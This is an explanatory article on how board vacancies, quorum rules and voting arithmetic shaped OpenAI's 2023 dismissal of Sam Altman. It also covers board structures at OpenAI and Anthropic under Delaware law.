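# Board composition and vacant seats at AI developers

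## What does a board do at an AI company, and when is a seat vacant?

A company's board of directors has final authority over its management. It appoints and supervises the chief executive, and can dismiss them. At the companies building the most advanced AI, directors are therefore the people best placed to overrule a chief executive who wants to release a risky model or sign a bad deal.

The best-known test of that power came at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its nine-member board lost three directors in 2023 and could not agree on replacements. That November, four of the remaining six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to his post within days. It is hard to judge whether the missing directors made a difference, partly because people use "empty seat" for several different situations.

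### What directors decide, and what they leave to managers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware, as are most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, directors either manage a company's business themselves or direct the people who do. In practice they direct, by choosing a chief executive who hires and manages everyone else.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes the bylaws (internal rules on board size, elections, meetings and votes) that the company adopted in January 2016. They show how little a board can be legally required to do. OpenAI's board had to meet only once a year. The president, who was also the chief executive, ran the business subject to the board's control. The directors could remove any officer with or without cause, though officers kept any rights they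 had under an employment contract.

Directors keep a fairly short list of decisions for themselves. The most important is hiring and dismissing the chief executive. They also set the chief executive's pay, which the 2016 bylaws required the board or one of its committees to find "just and reasonable" before approving it.

Boards also decide on large transactions. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company also legally bound to pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that controls it took the name OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake. OpenAI's *Our structure* records that the nonprofit's directors approved the terms unanimously.

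A board also oversees risk. The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation. The Foundation can halt the release of a model, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the company's original plan. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that, as of October 2026, its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

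Managers decide almost everything else, including most of what determines whether a model is safe, such as who works on it, how long they test it and what they write down. Directors therefore learn about the company largely from the people they are supposed to supervise. Delaware law allows this, and fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. Directors may also be able to inspect records themselves. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, for example, gave every director the right to examine the company's books and records, though a director has to suspect something before knowing which records to ask for.

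A chief executive who withholds information can weaken a board's supervision even if the directors keep all their votes. OpenAI's directors made roughly this complaint in 2023, when they wrote in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work. The lawyers who reviewed the episode for LegalTech News connected the wording to the duty of care, a director's legal obligation to learn the important facts before deciding. They also doubted that the directors had met that duty, because the directors were so poorly prepared for the reaction of staff and investors.

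### Three ways of choosing directors

Shareholders elect the directors at an ordinary company and can remove them. Large investors often negotiate a seat as a condition of investing. Fortune (2023) treated OpenAI as an oddity because the investors who financed its business had no seat and no vote. Founders can also dominate a shareholder election if they hold enough votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a company they jointly control, have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and holders of Anthropic's public shares have the other 49.9%.

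The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's board. The founders' 50.1% counts only in elections for the remaining seats. The trustees can only choose and remove directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so they would have to act through the directors they elect.

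At many nonprofits, the sitting directors choose their colleagues and successors, an arrangement known as a self-perpetuating board. OpenAI's founders set up their nonprofit's board this way. The nonprofit had no shares, and its only "members", the people entitled to elect directors, were the directors then serving. If they disagreed about a replacement, no outside voters could settle the matter.

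One company's board can choose the board of another. The OpenAI Foundation's directors appoint every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time, so the Group's investors do not elect its board even though they own most of its shares.

### Seats, directors and quorums

The number of authorised seats on a board is the number of directors that the company's rules currently provide for, whether or not those seats are filled. The number of directors in office is the number serving. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, a vacancy existed whenever "the actual number of directors is less than the authorized number for any reason". A vacancy could therefore result from a resignation, a death, a removal, or a decision to add a seat before finding someone to fill it.

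Applying the definition requires knowing how many seats the board has, as well as who its directors are. The 2016 bylaws allowed between one and seven directors, with the members setting the number from time to time. The 2017 form lists three directors: Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark, who was also the president. The board was full if the members had set the number at three, but it had four vacancies if they had set it at seven.

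A quorum is the minimum number of directors who must be present for a vote to be valid. A company can base it on the number of directors in office, as OpenAI did in 2016, or on the number of authorised seats, which is Delaware's default. The second method includes vacant seats, so it can leave a depleted board unable to act.

A non-employee director is one who does not work at the company. An independent director is a non-employee director whom the board judges free of ties that could sway them, though definitions vary. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News exclude anyone affiliated with the company or its investors, and anyone who has received significant payments from the company. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors after its October 2025 restructuring and describes all of them except Altman as independent. This is the company's own judgement, and a stricter test might produce a different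 count.

Boards do much of their detailed work through committees, small groups of directors. A committee examines one subject and reports back, or makes the decision itself if the board has delegated that power. A Delaware committee can have just one director and exercise nearly all of the board's authority over the business, although it cannot change the bylaws. Some committees restrict who can serve on them. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws barred staff from the audit committee, along with anyone who had a material financial interest in a business dealing with the company. A board can therefore have enough directors to hold a vote but too few who are eligible for a particular committee.

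### Four situations that people call an empty seat

The plainest case is an authorised seat that nobody holds, which is a vacancy under OpenAI's bylaws. Under the default rule in the Delaware Code, the directors still in office may fill the seat, even if there are too few of them for a quorum or only one remains. The rule sets no deadline, and seats can stay open for years. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Laster (2020) recounts an older case in which shareholders raised the number of seats from seven to ten in 1939, and five years later the company still hadn't filled any of the three new seats.

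A board can also shrink without leaving a vacancy when a director leaves and the company's rules give no fixed size, or only a range within which nobody has set a number. Under the *Quorum and Voting* section of the Commonwealth Code of the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory, if a board has a variable size and nobody has prescribed a number, the quorum depends on how many directors were in office just before the meeting.

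Companies with a set number of board seats can also eliminate vacancies by lowering that number. At Applied Energetics, a struggling defence contractor, one of six directors resigned in December 2010 and the board appointed no replacement. At a meeting in July 2012, a director suggested cutting the board from six seats to three to save money, and two more directors resigned. The minutes went unsigned, but Laster thought there was strong evidence that the board had made the cut. If so, the company had no vacancies instead of three, and half as many directors supervising it as before the resignations.

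The directors OpenAI lost in 2023 fall into one of these two categories, depending on how many seats were authorised at the time. The 2016 bylaws cannot settle this, because they capped the board at seven and it later reached nine, so the members must have changed the limit in between.

An unused right to appoint a director is different again, because the board may look complete. When Anthropic announced its trust, it gave the trustees the right to elect a number of directors that would grow in stages to a majority of the board. Such a right can go unused while someone else holds the seat, or before the company has created the seat. The board then lacks a director who answers to the holder of the right. The other directors may be unable to appoint one, because Delaware's default rule for seats belonging to a particular class of shares gives the power to fill a vacancy to the remaining directors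 elected by that class. If there are none, the shareholder generally has to fill the seat.

Finally, a seat can be effectively vacant for a single decision when its holder has to abstain, usually because of a personal interest in the matter. Delaware law does not flatly forbid such a director from voting, but many boards ask the conflicted person to stay out. The law shields a transaction from challenge if, among other conditions, a majority of the directors without an interest approve it knowing the facts. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let conflicted directors count towards the quorum, so a meeting could go ahead with fewer directors voting.

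An observer attends board meetings but, unlike an abstaining director, has no vote on anything. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 as a full director but is only an observer on OpenAI Group's board. He holds no Group seat, so his lack of a vote there does not make a seat vacant. The recusal from all OpenAI matters that the Foundation announced for him applies to his work as an adviser at a US government AI standards centre and does not restrict his vote on the Foundation's board.

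### How an empty seat might matter

An empty seat could weaken a board's supervision of the chief executive in several ways. The board may lose expertise if, for instance, the departed director was the only one able to judge whether a safety test was any good. It also loses that person's arguments, and Delaware judges have long presumed that an absent director might have talked the majority out of its decision. Committee work falls on fewer people, so the same directors may end up reviewing the accounts, the chief executive's pay and the safety evidence. If the departed director was not an employee, executives make up a larger share of the remaining board.

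A board with an even number of directors can deadlock, with neither side having the majority it needs to act. Shareholders can normally break a deadlock by replacing directors, and if they cannot, a Delaware court can appoint a custodian when the deadlock threatens the business with irreparable harm. On a self-perpetuating board, only the deadlocked directors can elect new ones. Employees and investors may also be slower to accept a drastic decision from a depleted board. The lawyers in LegalTech News thought six directors was already rather few for a company that investors were about to value at $86 billion.

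But a smaller board can often decide faster because it has fewer people to consult and persuade. And if the missing director would have backed management, the empty seat makes it easier for the others to overrule the chief executive.

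## How did OpenAI's nine-member board shrink to six?

At the start of 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had nine directors. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, which American charities file every year, names all nine and counts six as independent. The other three were chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

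| Director | Position in early 2023 | OpenAI employee | Status on the eve of the November vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | In office |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Yes | In office |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes | In office |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | No | In office |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | In office |
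| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | No | In office |
| Reid Hoffman | Founder of LinkedIn and investor | No | Left in January or March |
| Shivon Zilis | Director of operations at Neuralink | No | Left on 23 March |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman from Texas | No | Left on 13 July |

All three directors who left were non-employees, and nobody replaced them.

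### The three departures

Hoffman was the first to leave, though sources disagree about when. Loeber compiled *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* from archived web pages and tax filings the day after Altman's dismissal. He found that the press had reported Hoffman's resignation in March 2023, while Hoffman's LinkedIn profile dated it to January. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists him among that year's directors, which fits either date. He may have left some weeks before the press reported it.

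Hoffman said he left to avoid conflicts with his investments. He had co-founded Inflection, a rival AI company, in 2022. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) covers evidence unsealed in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against Altman and the company. In messages from October 2022, Sutskever told colleagues that he felt betrayed. Altman was more forgiving and credited Hoffman with supporting OpenAI when nobody else would, but he thought starting Inflection had been careless. A reader who commented on Loeber's timeline, citing the news site Semafor, wrote that Altman had forced Hoffman out. That claim is second-hand, but the messages show tension over Hoffman's position months before he left.

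Zilis resigned on 23 March 2023 without a public explanation. Many people assumed she left because she worked for Musk at Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and had children with him, but the timing doesn't fit very well. She testified at the 2026 trial that she told Altman and Brockman about the children in July 2022, according to Piedmont Exedra's report *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. The board discussed whether she should stay and decided that she could, and she later voted for a contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. The commenter on Loeber's post suggested instead that she left because Musk had begun to criticise OpenAI heavily in public. Altman had emailed Musk in February 2023 to say how much the criticism hurt.

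Hurd left on 13 July 2023 to run for president. American charities have to stay out of election campaigns, so a candidate is an awkward director for one. His campaign ended in October. In a deposition that Heath quotes, Toner said Altman had proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while still expecting him to rejoin the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this would be very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner worried that a director whose campaign the chief executive had funded would find it hard to supervise him.

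OpenAI had replaced directors quickly before. D'Angelo joined two months after Musk left in February 2018, and Toner had just joined when Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave up his seat in autumn 2021. In 2023 the board went four months without replacing Hurd and at least eight without replacing Hoffman.

### Were the three seats vacant in law?

A seat could be legally vacant in late 2023 only if OpenAI still authorised it, and the public documents do not show how many seats it authorised then. The limit in 2016 was seven, but OpenAI reported eight voting directors on its tax returns for both 2019 and 2020, and Hurd's arrival in May 2021 brought the total to nine. The directors had therefore probably raised the limit to at least eight by the end of 2019 and at least nine by the middle of 2021, unless they had overlooked their own rules.

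These documents don't show whether OpenAI changed its number of board seats in 2023. The members, who were the directors themselves, could have left it at nine, with three seats vacant, or lowered it after each resignation, leaving a full board of six. The tax returns give the number of directors serving at the end of the year, not the number of seats. In the 2023 return, OpenAI said it had not significantly changed its governing documents since filing the previous return. But Loeber could find no sign of that previous return in mid-November 2023, so the answer may cover only the period after Altman's dismissal. And if the bylaws still worked as they had in 2016, the members could change the number of seats within the permitted range by a vote, without amending any governing documents.

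The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in 2015 sets no board size. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes one exhibit as the nonprofit's articles of incorporation and quotes a statement of purpose that differs from the one in the 2015 certificate, so OpenAI probably rewrote at least one of its founding documents later. Establishing how many seats the board had in 2023 would require the bylaws then in force or a resolution in which the members set the number for that year.

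The legal answer would have made little practical difference to the search for new directors. The same people set the number of seats and elected the directors, so they could have created a seat and filled it if they had agreed on a candidate, but they couldn't agree.

### From two-thirds non-employees to half

Each departure raised the share of board seats held by Altman and people who worked for him. Non-employees held six of nine seats at the start of the year, five of eight after the first departure, four of seven after Zilis resigned, and three of six after Hurd left in July.

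In May 2023, between the second and third departures, Altman told US senators that the nonprofit's board was majority independent. If independent means not working for the company, that was true by a margin of one director. The third departure, two months later, ended that majority.

OpenAI seems to have defined independence differently. According to Toner's deposition, an independent director was one with no financial interest in OpenAI, and Altman himself supposedly qualified. Counting him, four of the remaining six directors could still have been independent after Hurd left. This is a strange way to count if the point is to supervise the chief executive. Altman's independence was doubtful even by that definition, because the directors learned in 2023 that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary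 of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, he took no fees or share of the profits from it. Toner objected that he hadn't told the board.

The stricter LegalTech News test, which rules out ties to investors and significant payments from the company, suggests the opposite. Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and organisations related to OpenAI's nonprofit paid Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each in 2022. If those payments were ordinary directors' fees, most definitions would ignore them. If they were not, the three directors who left all failed the test, and the independent share of the board rose from three of nine to three of six. Even then, the number of people willing and able to challenge Altman did not grow, because the board had only lost directors who were neither insiders nor independent.

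### The search for replacements

*Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, by Metz, Mickle and Isaac of the New York Times, gave the first detailed account in November 2023. Two people familiar with the board's deliberations told the reporters that the directors had vetted four candidates for one position and could not agree on any of them. They said the stalemate further divided Altman and Brockman from the other directors.

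Toner and McCauley described the disagreement under oath in 2025. Toner testified that the board had deadlocked over adding another AI safety specialist and that Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock. She agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that he had been dragging his feet. She recalled that the people he proposed instead generally had backgrounds in commercial startups.

Heath names four AI risk researchers whom OpenAI considered: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. They may not be the same four candidates mentioned in the New York Times. Neither account connects the two groups, and the Times's four may have included some of Altman's suggestions. Christiano became a director in September 2026.

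Hagey's reporting, as TBPN Digest summarises it, puts the blame more firmly on Altman and Brockman, who repeatedly blocked the safety candidates that other directors wanted, including Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Toner and McCauley wanted a safety specialist because they felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. Two incidents gave them some reason to want help. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. A director heard about the test by chance in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

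Altman's candidates also met opposition. One was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. McCauley testified that she doubted whether Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. She recalled, with some hesitation, that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor and that Taylor had mentioned how long he had known Altman and how many connections they shared. Taylor did not join the board until the settlement that followed Altman's dismissal in 2023.

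Altman's reasons for resisting the safety candidates are harder to find, since most of the public information comes from directors who voted to dismiss him. One possible objection is that the board already had close ties to Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had once employed Toner. She and McCauley also sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. Loeber thought this made the two likely to vote together, and that one of them should have given up her seat. Cotra would have been a third director from the same circle. Altman could also have argued that a company with a $10 billion investment and a suddenly famous product needed a director who had run a large business.

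But with three vacant seats, the directors could have appointed one candidate of each kind and still had a seat left. None of the accounts explains why they did not reach that compromise.

It is also unclear how two people could have blocked anyone. Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the members voting could elect a director. Until Hurd left in July, the four non-employees outnumbered the three executives and could have elected a safety specialist without them. After July, they would have needed one executive's vote, and Sutskever was the obvious person to ask. Either Hurd and then Sutskever declined to support the safety candidates, or the directors did not want to add a colleague over the chief executive's objection. The second explanation seems to me more likely to be at least part of the reason, because boards usually try to avoid contested votes.

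Metz and colleagues wrote that the directors had disagreed for months, while Hagey wrote that they were deadlocked for a year over which safety expert to choose. If the deadlock had lasted a full year by November 2023, it began in late 2022, when all nine directors were still in office. In that case, the search began as a plan to enlarge the board and became a search for replacements after directors left. McCauley's testimony fits this, since she described a process of trying to expand the board.

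### How a single seat became decisive

By the spring of 2023, losing one more outside director could have changed who controlled the board, whereas it would have made little difference when the board had nine members, six of them non-employees.

In April 2023, with seven directors left, Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, which gave people access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors, and Altman argued that this conflict of interest had grown too large. Toner testified that the email surprised her. The directors had already discussed conflicts in detail and agreed to draw the line at close involvement with a company that trained its own competing models, which Quora did not do. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that having a customer on the board was causing confusion inside OpenAI.

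Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before doing anything more drastic, and the matter went quiet. She later learned that Altman had either never had that conversation or had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic. She concluded that he and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo, because he had become a more active supervisor after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. But Loeber, who had no part in the quarrel, thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe, since Hoffman had left over less direct conflicts. If D'Angelo had left in April, the board would have had three executives and three non-employees three months before Hurd's departure produced the same split.

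The dispute over Toner came in October, when the board had six directors. She had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for her research centre at Georgetown on how outsiders can work out what governments and AI companies intend to do. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the race to cut corners on safety that it may have set off. *Decoding Intentions* also praised Anthropic for initially holding back its own chatbot, Claude.

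Altman met Toner to complain, then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. Metz and colleagues, whose newspaper saw the email, report that he called the paper dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating it. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the paper as academic work. Both positions are reasonable. A regulator might well take a director's published criticism as a sign of deeper trouble, but OpenAI presumably knew when it chose an AI policy researcher as a director that she would publish on the subject.

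Altman's next step did more damage than the complaint itself. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, a Bloomberg report from December 2023, describes him speaking to directors separately and suggesting to some that the others already agreed Toner should resign. He allegedly told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", a description McCauley resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. According to the same report, Altman offered during the talks about his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views, so he seems to have accepted at least part of the accusation.

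The choice of McCauley makes sense given the vote count. Under the 2016 bylaws, the members could remove a director without cause. If an ordinary majority was enough, removing Toner from a board of six took four votes. Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted for it. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had supported her departure at one point, which would have made three. The fourth vote had to come from McCauley or D'Angelo, and either might have given way on hearing that the other outside directors had decided.

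If Toner had left, three of the five remaining directors would have been executives. Those three could then have elected whomever they liked to every empty seat, ending the argument over safety candidates. Adding one director from the safety list would instead have given the non-employees a four-to-three majority. This reasoning depended on the executives voting together, and Sutskever would soon show that they would not.

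The move against Altman probably began before the quarrel. Bloomberg's sources said that directors had begun discussing his removal earlier that autumn, and Toner said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that serious talks were already under way when he tried to push her out. She said his conduct further damaged the directors' trust in him. McCauley, questioned in 2025, agreed that it was one of at least six incidents behind the decision. Another was the failure to fill the empty seats with independent directors and a safety specialist.

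Sutskever had been losing confidence in Altman for his own reasons, and Altman had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October. Shortly after taking part in the discussions about removing Toner, Sutskever sided with her. On Friday 17 November 2023 he read Altman the board's decision over a video call. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, dates the vote to the day before. D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman from the board without inviting him to the meeting, which left the four of them in charge of OpenAI.

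## How do empty seats change who can win a vote?

The four directors who dismissed Altman were the smallest possible majority of a six-member board. Under the quorum rule OpenAI adopted in 2016, four was also the smallest number who could hold a valid meeting of that board. On the nine-member board of January 2023, they would have needed a fifth director.

### Majorities on a shrinking board

A motion passes by simple majority when more than half the directors support it. When all n directors are present, it needs n/2 votes, rounded down, plus one, so nine directors need five votes and six need four.

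When a motion needs votes from more than half of the sitting directors, losing a director doesn't always reduce the number of votes needed. A board that goes from nine directors to eight still needs five votes, but opponents can now defeat a motion with four votes instead of five. Going from eight to seven lowers the requirement to four, and it stays at four with six directors. Losing a director therefore makes motions harder to pass when it leaves an even number of directors.

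Abstaining doesn't help a motion. Under the bylaws OpenAI adopted in 2016, the board acted by a majority of the directors present, not of the votes cast. A motion with three votes in favour, two against and one abstention would have failed, because three is not a majority of six.

All three directors who left OpenAI's board in 2023 were non-employees, so the three executives kept their votes while the number of non-employee votes fell. The table shows how many non-employees would have been needed to outvote the executives if the executives had all voted together and every director had attended.

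| Directors in office | Votes needed | Non-employee directors | Non-employees needed to outvote three executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 6 | Five of the six |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | All five |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | All four |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Impossible without an executive's vote |

In January, the non-employee directors could have dismissed Altman, the chief executive, even if one of them dissented. After one resigned, they could still have dismissed him until July, but only unanimously, so the support of one non-employee was enough to keep him in his job. After Hurd left, Altman needed no non-employee's support as long as Brockman and Sutskever stayed loyal, but Sutskever did not.

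### The three-three tie

A tied vote defeats a motion, since half is not a majority. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws had the president chair board meetings but gave no one an extra vote to break ties.

A six-member board that elects its own directors can get stuck in a three-three split, because adding a director to break the tie takes four votes, and so does changing the number of seats. The 2016 bylaws called for annual elections, but each director stayed in office until a successor was elected, so a deadlocked election would have kept all six in place.

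A theory that spread online within days of Altman's dismissal holds that the board had shrunk because its two sides were too evenly matched to appoint anyone. In this account, Altman believed he had Sutskever's support and tried to remove Toner, which would have let him choose the next directors and given his side lasting control. But he was wrong about Sutskever, and the other side suddenly had four votes. It could not be sure of keeping them, so it used them at once and without warning.

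One objection is that the directors had no need to hurry, because Altman lacked the votes to remove Toner. A motion to remove her would have failed on a three-to-three tie if Sutskever had backed Altman, and by four to two if he hadn't. Barring Toner from voting on her own removal would have turned the tie into a three-to-two vote against her, but the 2016 bylaws don't support this. Their conflict-of-interest rules deal with contracts and transactions.

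Altman probably didn't need a vote to remove Toner. A formal motion to expel her would have turned a disagreement into open conflict, and he could get the same result without a majority by making her position uncomfortable enough that she resigned. This explanation fits how he approached the directors one at a time.

Another objection is that the board could have negotiated a replacement for Toner. That would have kept the board's balance, though. If Altman had been worried only about her paper, he could have offered to let her choose her successor, but there is no sign that he did.

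The theory explains the last few weeks well, but the months before less well. An even split can't explain why the non-employees elected nobody before July, when they still had a majority. The theory also treats the two sides as fixed blocs, although the decisive event was one person changing sides.

The tie was also less stable than it looks, because it held only if everyone turned up. Under the 2016 bylaws, any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice by telephone or email. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but it didn't have to mention what the vote would be about. Four of the six made a quorum. Suppose the three executives had come to such a meeting to elect a new director:

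- If all three non-employees had attended, the motion would have tied and failed.
- If one or two had attended, it would have passed by three to one or three to two.
- If none had attended, there would have been no quorum and no vote.

The non-employee directors could block the motion if they all attended or all stayed away, but they could lose if only some attended. If only one of them had come to vote against it, that director's presence would have completed the quorum needed to pass it. The bylaws offered some protection by letting directors join by telephone or video and send a proxy to vote for them in elections. But one director missing a call could still have ended the deadlock permanently.

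### How many directors have to be there

OpenAI's 2016 quorum was a majority of the directors in office, while the default under section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law is a majority of all authorised seats. The two are the same when the board is full, but as directors leave, OpenAI's quorum can fall while the Delaware default does not. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI had nine authorised seats throughout.

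| Directors in office | Quorum, counting directors in office | Absentees who can block a meeting | Quorum, counting nine seats | Absentees who can block a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | No valid meeting is possible |

With six directors in office, the 2016 rule required four to attend, and three of those four could pass a motion. The default rule would have required five. Three votes would still have been enough, but any two directors could have stopped all business by not attending.

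The quorum rule makes a large difference to what happened in November 2023. If neither Altman nor Brockman was at the meeting that dismissed Altman, the four directors present made up exactly a quorum under the 2016 rule. Under the default rule, with nine authorised seats, they would have been one short of the five needed, and the vote would have been invalid. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, the remaining four would still have been one short. They could have filled empty seats, but they could not have appointed an interim chief executive.

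It therefore matters whether OpenAI had quietly cut seats as directors left. With six authorised seats, both rules set the quorum at four. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had kept its 2016 quorum rule, in which case the number of seats made no difference. It may instead have cut the seats, or the four directors may have made a mistake that nobody pursued.

Delaware law lets a company's bylaws lower the quorum, but not below a third of the total number of directors. A nonprofit can go lower if its certificate of incorporation allows it, but OpenAI's 2015 certificate did not. With nine seats, at least three directors would have had to attend for a quorum, however few remained in office.

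### The same people, wearing a different hat

Under the 2016 bylaws, OpenAI's directors were also the nonprofit's "members", and they had to act as members to elect or remove one another or to amend the bylaws. Anyone who stopped being a director immediately stopped being a member. The distinction mattered because the two roles had different procedures.

As directors, they could act without a meeting only if all of them agreed in writing. If one refused, they had to hold a meeting, and every director, including a chief executive whose job was at stake, was entitled to notice.

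As members, the directors could act in writing with as many signatures as the votes they would need at a fully attended meeting, which is four for a board of six. The bylaws allowed this "without prior notice", so four directors could remove a colleague by email before that person knew anyone was considering it. Delaware law requires prompt notice to the members who didn't sign, but only after the action is taken.

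Anyone trying to dismiss a chief executive who was also a director could combine the two procedures:

1. Four of the six members sign a written consent removing the chief executive, and any ally, from the board. They don't have to tell either of them beforehand.
2. Those two immediately stop being directors and members. The board now has four directors.
3. The four sign a unanimous written consent dismissing the chief executive from the job. It is unanimous because nobody who disagrees is still on the board.

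If the four directors had instead begun by dismissing Altman as chief executive, they would have needed a properly called board meeting, with 48 hours' notice to him and Brockman. They removed Brockman without inviting him to their meeting. Under these rules, that would be a defect in an ordinary board meeting but not in a decision by the members. It is unclear whether they took the steps in this order.

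Altman could have used the same procedure to remove Toner without a meeting if he had collected four signatures. Written consent also meant that neither side could benefit from a poorly attended meeting, since it always needed a majority of all directors, not just those present.

All of this depends on OpenAI's bylaws. By 2023 OpenAI had changed at least their limit of seven directors, and it may also have changed the rules on consent and notice.

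OpenAI's original documents also conflict with each other. The certificate of incorporation filed in December 2015 states that the corporation "shall not have any members", but the bylaws adopted a month later made every director a member and based most of the company's election rules on that. Under Delaware law, a certificate overrides conflicting bylaws, so a director removed by four signatures might have argued that the members had no power to remove anyone because there were no members. The bylaws allowed the board itself to remove a director only as far as the certificate permitted, and the certificate did not mention removal. On that reading, nobody had a clear power to remove a director.

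A court might well have avoided such an odd result, because the members and the directors were the same people. OpenAI may also have corrected the certificate later. But a dismissed director with good lawyers would have had a legal argument to make.

### What Delaware law does when a company's own rules run out

Section 223 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, by default, lets a majority of the remaining directors, or a sole remaining director, fill vacancies without a quorum. If no directors are left, an officer or a shareholder can call a shareholders' meeting to elect some, or ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order an election. The court can also order an election at the request of shareholders with at least 10% of the votes if the directors in office make up less than a majority of the whole board.

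None of this would have helped OpenAI much in 2023. Its 2016 bylaws replaced the default rule and had the members fill vacancies, but the default would have produced the same deadlock, because four of the six people would have had to agree under either rule. A court-ordered election helps when shareholders can outvote the board, but OpenAI's only voters were the same six people who already disagreed.

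Section 226 lets the court respond to a deadlock by appointing a custodian, an outsider who takes over some or all of the board's powers while the business carries on. The court can limit the custodian to casting the deciding vote. One ground for an appointment is a deadlock that threatens the business with irreparable harm. That would have been hard to show at OpenAI in the autumn of 2023, when the company was growing extremely fast.

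The other relevant ground is easier to meet because an applicant doesn't have to prove any harm to the business. The court can act when the voters are so divided that they fail to elect successors to directors whose terms have expired. Nonprofits have members instead of shareholders, so under the 2016 bylaws any one of the six directors could have applied after a failed annual election. The applicant would also have had to send the papers to Delaware's Attorney General, because OpenAI is a charity. Understandably, nobody tried this, since it would have made the quarrel public and let a judge choose the person with the tie-breaking vote.

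The Applied Energetics case, which Vice Chancellor Travis Laster decided in 2020, shows what happens when a board keeps acting after it falls below its quorum. The company, a struggling defence contractor, had probably cut its board from six seats to three. By 2016 the only director left was George Farley, who also ran the business. Acting alone, he issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The company later went to court to undo both decisions.

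Applied Energetics' quorum was a majority of the whole board. That meant two directors if the board had three seats, or four if the reduction from six seats had never taken effect. Farley alone could not meet either requirement, so he could not hold a valid meeting.

The remaining argument was that he could act in writing. Delaware lets a board act without a meeting if all its members consent, and he was the only director. Laster rejected this argument because written consent is a substitute for a meeting, so directors can use it only for things they could have done at one. Laster held that the share issue and the salary were invalid.

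Farley could easily have obtained a quorum of two, because Section 223 allowed him to appoint someone to an empty seat. The new director would also have had to review his pay.

Under the Farley decision, a board with too few directors left for a quorum based on authorised seats can fill its vacancies and do very little else. The remaining directors cannot get around this by unanimous written consent. If OpenAI had had nine authorised seats and Delaware's default quorum, its four directors would have been in Farley's position, because they would have needed five for a quorum.

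### Two thirds of the non-employee directors

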